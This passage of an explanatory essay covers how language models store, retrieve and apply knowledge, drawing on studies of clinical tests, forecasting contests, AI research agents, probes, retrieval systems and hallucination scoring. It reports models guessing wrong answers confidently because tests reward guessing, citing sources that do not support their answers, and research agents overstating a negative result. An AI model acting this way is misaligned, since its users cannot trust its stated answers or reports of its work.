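The model that did better on exam questions did worse on script concordance questions, which is some evidence that the test measures a different ability and isn't just a harder exam. But it might only measure how candidates use the scale. In the example above, a model that answers +2 correctly recognises that the new information makes the diagnosis more likely, but loses half a point for being too emphatic. The scoring also rewards agreement with doctors rather than truth. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks can share a mistake, and a model that avoided it would lose marks.

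The same model did much better on other clinical tests. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study in the journal *Science* in which o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. On 143 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3 per cent of the time and put it first 52 per cent of the time. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, identifies the version as o1-preview. Since this model scored below GPT-4o on script concordance, a reader who saw only one of the studies would have the wrong idea of its judgement.

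The amount of information the model receives may partly explain this. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on a study of 21 models, which were getting better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive patient information but still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking. The study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026 and scored the models in five areas of clinical reasoning, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026).

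Doctors have usually picked out the relevant findings before a case appears in a medical journal, which is part of judgement. This fits the idea that models have more medical knowledge than they can apply. But missing information makes diagnosis harder for doctors too, so the models' loss of accuracy would be good evidence of a separate weakness in judgement only if it were larger than the doctors' loss. The o1-preview scores are also weak evidence about current models, because o1-preview dates from 2024.

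### Forecasts scored after the event

Forecasts can be judged without relying on expert opinion. Forecasters give the probability of an event, and scorers wait to see whether it happens. A single forecast proves little, because an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen 30 per cent of the time. Over many questions, scorers can use a measure such as the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

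Suppose an event really does have a 70 per cent chance of happening. The expected scores for an honest forecast of 70 per cent and an exaggerated one of 90 per cent are:

70 per cent: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

90 per cent: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

Forecasters therefore do best if they apply what they know to the new question and don't overstate how sure they are. So forecasting tests both of the abilities that separated Dr Adams from Dr Brown.

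Forecasting also prevents models from answering from memory. When the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it pointed out that the answers can't have leaked into a model's training data because nobody knows them yet. Human forecasters were still ahead at the time, but Metaculus projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

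On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost, and those whose forecasts stayed closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, though, and the competition covered only about four months.

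Metaculus also compares bots directly with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
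| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie does not extend to AI forecasters in general.

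These results count against the view that language models can recite facts but can't apply them. However, forecasting may need less judgement than people assume, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues. Its author, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks models' judgement is generally worse than ours because they haven't learned from living how things tend to go. But human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and a model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

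This is a plausible account of how the bots succeed, but it could easily become an excuse for never crediting machines with judgement. In the eighteenth century people saw fast mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but once machines could do it, people dismissed it as mindless. If judgement means applying general knowledge to a new case and knowing how sure to be, the best bots seem to have a good deal of it on questions that resolve within a few months.

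Developers deserve some of the credit for their bots' forecasts. Hindustan Times describes how companies combine several models and rerun their bots on past questions, using only the information available at the time, to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. People also chose each question and defined what would count as an answer. Much of the judgement in research or medicine goes into deciding what to ask, and forecasting competitions don't test that.

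### Research reviewed by people working on the same question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of these decisions to AI agents. They gave the agents the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data going into a certain kind of prediction model. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge whether the work would be useful to them.

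Each agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to specialised chips and the open web. The agents did all the engineering needed for the research. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found and fixed the fault. The researchers stepped in only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

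The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance. They had found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong in deciding what the evidence showed and what to do next. The agent working on changes in data tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

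The agents had warnings that their work wasn't good enough. Each could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that human experts later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. It is as if Dr Brown had listed her 25 doubtful cases and then treated them all herself. But the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, because it saw only bad papers and, as Kirgis and colleagues admit, might have rejected good ones too.

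Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. These results make it less likely that the failures were peculiar to one model or its software.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they say this could have affected how they designed and interpreted the experiment. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents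 lacked judgement, creativity or sound logic.

This is still better evidence of a real gap between knowledge and judgement than the medical tests, because the same agents succeeded at the engineering and failed at the research decisions in one project. But the gap may depend on feedback. A missing directory crashes a machine at once, but the results from a badly chosen dataset can look normal. Developers can check forecasting bots against thousands of past events, but there is no comparable record of which research ideas were worth pursuing. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't give human researchers the same six days, so we can't tell from their experiment how many people would have failed too.

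## Where a model's facts are stored, and whether they can be removed from it

A model learns facts gradually during pretraining. Suppose a page in the training data says that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The training algorithm slightly changes many weights to make "Boardwalk" more probable after the words that precede it. The same weights also help to predict other text, so training on later pages may partly undo the change. If many pages mention the gig, the small changes add up.

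A language model's weights don't have room for all of its training text. Patel estimates in a podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token of its training text. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, calls what remains a "hazy recollection" of the documents. Individual facts don't have their own places in the weights either. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that memorised text is hard to pinpoint and is probably spread widely across the weights. Correcting the paracetamol limit in a model is therefore much harder than correcting it in a database.

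### Why a stored fact may not come out

How models use stored facts is difficult to study because researchers can't be sure what was in the internet text the models were trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They trained small language models on everyone's biography and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

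When the training data contained one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, the models answered only 9.7 per cent of these questions correctly. They answered over 96 per cent correctly when the data contained five versions of each biography, with the same facts but the sentences reworded and shuffled. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that varied wording ties a fact more closely to the person's name. A model that has seen only one version may be able to produce the employer only after the sentences that came before it in the biography.

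Even models that recalled the facts perfectly could fail to use them. One could give everyone's birth month but still could not tell whether the month was even-numbered after 25,000 training examples. Models that had to compare two people's universities or subjects by a fixed ranking of 100 options did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million examples. Models could do both tasks when they were allowed to write out the relevant facts first, in both training and testing, because they no longer had to recall the facts and classify or compare them in one step.

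Writing things out didn't help with reverse searches, such as naming the person born on a given date in a given city. The models got almost none of these right unless the training text also gave the facts in that order. In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed some simple questions of these kinds, such as which of two politicians was born first.

Later models do much better but have some of the same weaknesses. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article up to where the fact appears and had it supply the missing name, date or place. Success on either of two versions of this task was enough. They then asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reversed it,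 such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

By these standards GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. The strongest models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts directly, and still failed on 11 to 12 per cent when they could write out intermediate steps. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 85 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63 per cent of those from the least visited.

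Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each task, it would encode 99 per cent of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66 per cent (0.9^4). In practice, a model that passes one task about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

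Multiple-choice questions provide evidence that doesn't depend on those definitions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce an answer, but reverse questions were no harder when they could choose from four options. The weights therefore seem to link the band and the club in both directions, but the model can't always use the link to produce the name.

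Without intermediate steps, GPT-5 answered reverse questions correctly for 74 per cent of the facts it had encoded, compared with 83 per cent for direct questions. Scores on reverse questions were near zero in 2023, but Allen-Zhu and Li made sure their biographies stated each fact in only one order, whereas the internet may well state a Wikipedia fact in both. With intermediate steps, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. In models trained to use such steps, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts the model had encoded but couldn't recall without them. These questions need no real reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues think the steps mainly help the model find the fact.

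### Right answers that a model never gives

Calderon and colleagues judged models only by their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, also looked at the numbers inside three smaller models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected the model's top answer and 1,000 sampled ones, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

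K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The example has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, so there are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma is more likely to generate the right answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer is true raises K to 0.625. A simple classifier, or "probe", that reads Gemma's internal numbers ranks all eight pairs correctly.

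Gekhman and colleagues had trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers in training. Over all the questions, its K was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference varied between models and was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama.

For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers is therefore of limited use. When the probe chose among the sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2 per cent, the score for the models' top answers, to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have been 32 per cent if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

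Some of that 9 per cent may be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first, especially if there are few wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues tested only small models and one wording of each question. But the gap appeared in all three models and for all four types of fact. This is good evidence that models can store facts without reliably stating them. The maker of the B58 counts as a stored fact because a measurement can detect it, but Gemma will probably answer "BMW" if a user asks.

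### Unfamiliar wording

Engineers might hope to use such probes to catch false statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well models' internal signs of truth hold up when statements are reworded, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of true and false statements. For each set, they calculated the chance that a probe would rate a random true statement above a random false one, which is 50 per cent for a probe that only guesses. On simple statements in their original wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 96 per cent.

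Haller and colleagues then added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, or negated them. They measured how unfamiliar the result was by its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The probes did worse as the statements became more unfamiliar. This wasn't just because old probes were being used on new text, since the researchers had trained new probes on the altered statements. The signs of truth weakened about as fast for questions that the model could answer correctly as for the full set.

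Gemma 3 4B was hardly affected, while Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, did worst on one of the probes. Translation weakened the signs of truth without making the text measurably less familiar, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 comparisons. But they compared two ordinary ways of asking a question, and some of their models were much stronger. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that stray punctuation and Yoda's grammar are much further from normal use. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may represent it in a way the probe can't read. Ordinary rewording is probably less of a problem for users than the word "brittle" suggests, but a probe tested on tidy sentences may not work on a nurse's hurried notes.

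### Looking facts up

If weights are a poor place to keep facts, developers can keep them in documents and have the model look them up. They call this retrieval-augmented generation, or simply retrieval. Suppose a nurse asks for the daily limit of Panadol for a woman who weighs 45 kilograms. A typical system works in four steps:

1. It searches a collection of documents for passages that share words with the question or resemble it in meaning. The search fails if the right page isn't in the collection, or if the page says "paracetamol" and nothing connects that to Panadol.
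2. It selects a few passages, because the model can take in only so much text. It may choose the leaflet for children, or last year's version of the guideline.
3. The model reads the passages along with the question. It may take a figure from the wrong row of a table, or give the usual 4 grams from its weights even though the page gives a lower limit for light patients.
4. The model writes an answer, often with a citation. It may cite a real page that doesn't contain the figure.

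If each step works 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all four steps work about 81 per cent of the time (0.95^4). Engineers use the same calculation for parts in series. A real system may do better, since the model sometimes detects that a passage is irrelevant and searches again.

In 2024, Varun Magesh and other researchers, mostly at Stanford, put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that search cases and statutes. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was about 17 per cent for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and 33 per cent for Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 without a legal database. Retrieval helped, but not enough for lawyers to rely on the answers without reading the sources. A real case that doesn't support the answer can be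 harder to spot than an invented one, because it exists and may even be on the right subject.

AI assistants had similar trouble with news in a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. The legal and news figures measure different faults, so they can't be compared directly, and newer systems may have lower rates. In both cases, though, the assistants sometimes cited sources that didn't support their answers.

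### The case for a cognitive core

In Patel's interview, Karpathy says that pretraining fills a model with knowledge and, separately, makes it intelligent. He thinks the knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on it too much and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and solve problems.

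Such a model would have to look up the facts it needs, and Karpathy thinks models use text in front of them much better than text they saw in training. He compares text in front of a model to working memory, and text from training to what a person remembers of something read a year ago. The facts would also be easier to update. If the paracetamol limit changed, a hospital could replace one page instead of waiting for a new model. Staff could also trace an answer to its page, if the citation was right.

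There is also a practical argument for keeping facts out of a model's weights. Goedecke points out in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that a large model uses weights that encode the order of the kings of England even when it is sorting someone's email. A small model with a search tool might run on a phone almost free. Small models have improved. GPT-3, with probably 175 billion parameters, scored about 44 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and Goedecke says that a Gemma model 58 times smaller gets about 65 per cent. But MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so this isn't evidence that the two can be separated.

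Goedecke doubts that a model's facts can be completely separated from its reasoning. People learn ways of reasoning from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. A doctor who has learned to suspect liver damage from a few memorable patients may not be able to state the rule without thinking of them. Larger models also seem to form broader concepts, such as "animal" as well as "dog", and good reasoning may need these.

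A model also needs background knowledge beyond drug names to look things up. For example, it must identify a patient's weight as relevant before it can search for the effect of weight.

### Models with fewer facts in their weights

Researchers have tried training models from the start to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes one method. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of documents and added database lookups to the text, and a smaller model learned to do the same for the rest of the training data. The facts went into the database, and a new model trained on the annotated text learned to look them up when needed. It was more factually precise than standard models of the same kind, and no worse at understanding language.

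In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the lookups more flexible and trained a model to copy the results. With 360 million parameters, the model predicted text better than models trained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is strong evidence that a very small model can state facts accurately without storing them. But if the larger models had to answer from memory, the comparison mainly shows the advantage of looking things up. The test also involves little reasoning.

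*HRM-Text* (2026) is more relevant to reasoning. It describes a compact model trained on 40 billion different tokens, whereas Patel puts Llama 3's training text at 15 trillion. The compact model still did well on two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K, and kept some general knowledge. Its training text was written as tasks, which may have prepared it especially for such tests. Nobody had yet connected it to a store of facts, so it was still unknown whether it could find and use facts it hadn't learned.

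Merullo and colleagues, at the AI company Goodfire, started instead with a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and removed parts that seemed to serve memorisation. They split the weights in three of its layers into components and estimated each component's average curvature, which is roughly how sharply altering the component raises the model's prediction error.

Suppose that altering one component of a model raises the error by 5 units on one passage out of 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, while altering another raises it by 0.1 on every passage. The average increases are 0.0005 and 0.1. The first component is probably used to recite that one passage, and the second is used in processing all of them. Merullo and colleagues removed components with low averages and compared the model's scores before and after.

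| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Editing the model reduced its accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model set out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

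The results fit Karpathy's idea in that the model could still reason and use a supplied text after losing some of its facts. The loss of arithmetic is a drawback in a model that may have to work out doses, though it could use a calculator. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the components they removed may hold precise methods of calculation as well as memories, and that memorised text may come back with further training. More importantly, the edited model kept at least 74 per cent of its score on tests of factual memory, and the common facts it kept may be the ones that reasoning depends on. The experiment didn't test how well a model would reason without them.

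*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes a more radical design, in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events throughout pretraining so that the model can't attach facts to them. The system also hides the names in each question and document, and restores them once the model has answered. The model then has to rely on the documents, as intended. But if the placeholders also covered the names of publishers, the model couldn't tell a national drug reference from a supplement seller's blog by name. If the two gave different limits for paracetamol, it would have to choose by how they were written, and the blog might sound more certain. Developers could attach ratings to sources, but someone would have to decide the ratings, and the model would still have to judge unrated pages.

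## Guessing, confidence and declining to answer

When a model can't find a fact in its weights or in a document, it often makes up an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

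Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain this in two steps. Pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training fails to remove them because developers judge models mainly by tests on which guessing earns a higher average score than declining to answer.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. The statements to be sorted are an equal mixture of true ones from the training text and false ones chosen at random. Any language model can sort them if a statement is accepted as true when the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. |V| is the number of valid statements, which include answers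 such as "I don't know".

This classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both mean that the model writes falsehoods:

- Suppose it accepts a share f of the false statements. The model writes each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least f of its output.
- Suppose it rejects true statements that make up a share m of the training text. A model that has learned the text's overall proportions gives the rejected statements about the same total probability, so they make up about m of its output as well. But it gives each true one a probability of at most 1/|E|. If there are far more false statements than valid ones, nearly all of that share must be false.

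The model's error rate is therefore at least about f + m. The classifier's error rate is (f + m)/2, because half of the mixture is true and half is false. This gives the paper's main result:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

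If someone's birthday isn't in the training text, a classifier can't tell the right date from a wrong one and will be wrong about half the time. Twice that rate is 100 per cent, and a model that picks one of 365 dates will indeed nearly always be wrong. Spelling, however, follows patterns that models can learn, so they rarely misspell words.

A model can also fail at a task that has a clear pattern if it represents the task badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as chunks rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

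Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), used a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are like the missing birthday. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Turing's method then gives an estimated 20 per cent chance that the next mention in the same kind of text will be about someone new. A pretrained model asked about birthdays in the same proportions should be wrong at least about 20 per cent of the time. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, because the training text mentions them many times.

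The estimate covers only facts missing from the model's training data. Models also fail to state facts they have stored, as Gemma did with the maker of the Volvo B58, so the true error rate may be higher.

Despite this result, a finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text badly, because people write "I don't know" much less often. The proof uses "calibration" to mean how well a model's probabilities match the training text, and in that sense a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated. More commonly, calibration means agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, and a model can improve at that while making fewer errors.

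### Why guessing pays on most tests

After pretraining, developers try to reduce hallucinations and measure their progress with tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a model that doesn't know the date will score higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". Because a lucky guess earns the same point as an answer the model knows, the scores can't be used to distinguish knowledge from luck.

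Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which another language model marks answers on a scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t with each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's chance of being right, its expected score for answering is:

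p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So with t at 0.75, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

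| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | 10 |

Model A has higher accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.75 it scores −60, compared with 40 for model B. If both models have the same knowledge, A's 40 extra guesses produced 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Those guesses were right 12.5 per cent of the time, so they would have raised A's score only at a threshold below 0.125.

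Many school exams have used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large. They also want the makers of established tests to adopt the rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence if developers choose models by their accuracy on all the other tests.

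The rule treats all errors alike, although a wrong birthday matters less than a wrong dose. It also puts every answer into one of three classes, even a partial answer such as "some time in autumn" for Kalai's birthday, which is neither wrong nor fully informative.

### Calibration and discrimination

To follow the threshold rule, a model must estimate its chance of being right on each question. Researchers judge these estimates in three ways.

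Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is, on average, from how often it is right. Researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and, in each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model has no calibration error if 90 per cent of the answers it gives at 90 per cent confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

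Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it, as Haller and colleagues did for their probes, by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

The Brier score works as it does for forecasts, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It gets worse if either calibration or discrimination is poor.

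Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

- Model C says it is 60 per cent confident every time.
- Model D says 90 per cent on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15 per cent on the other 40, of which 6 are right.
- Model E gives the same answers as D and sorts them into the same two groups, but says 99 per cent for the first group and 60 per cent for the second.

| Model | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score (lower is better) |
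|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 50% | 0.24 |
| D | 0 | 87.5% | 0.105 |
| E | 0.23 | 87.5% | 0.19 |

Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. At a threshold of 0.75, it would abstain on every question and score zero, while model D would answer 60 questions, get 6 wrong and score 36. Model E is badly overconfident, but an operator who has seen its record can make it as good as D by reading "99 per cent" as 90 and "60 per cent" as 15. This kind of correction would not help model C. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for abstention, as long as someone has a record from which to correct the numbers.

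Such a record applies only to questions like the ones in it. If model E moves from trivia to drug doses, the answers it gives with "99 per cent" confidence may no longer be right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator would have to collect a new record.

Pretrained models can be quite well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often it was right. They matched much less closely afterwards. At least in that case, the training that turned the model into a usable assistant made its confidence harder to interpret.

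### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one right answer. OpenAI built it so that graders could mark every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that, among the first models tested, those that spent longer reasoning declined to answer more often.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on this test. The last two columns here follow from its figures:

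| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of its answers that were right | Score per 100 questions at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −201 |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it made nearly three times as many errors as the newer model, and three out of four of its answers were wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, but a user who hears only the answers is more interested in their truth-ratio, the share of those answers that are true. The newer model's truth-ratio was 46 per cent, which is almost twice as high but still poor. Both models would have scored better at this threshold by never answering.

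Accuracy isn't a clean measure of stored facts either, because a model may abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues returned to this comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They report that the newer model became the more accurate of the two once the questions stated the scoring rule.

The *Nature* paper also tests whether stating the rule changes which methods look worthwhile. The researchers gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. Under the usual scoring, the precaution reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions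 stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for an error, the version with the precaution scored higher for every model at every penalty. (At a penalty of 0, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by always abstaining. They had been told exactly when a guess was worth making, which suggests that they overestimated their chances of being right. The precaution detects errors that vary between attempts, but it misses cases where a model gives the same wrong date twice.

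### Newer models on harder questions

The company Artificial Analysis designed a test, AA-Omniscience, to measure knowledge and errors separately. Its newest version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
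- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right, including partly right answers and refusals.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest setting, had the best accuracy, at 68 per cent, and a net score of 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. The remaining figures in this table follow from the definitions and are approximate:

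| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Share of its answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 93% |

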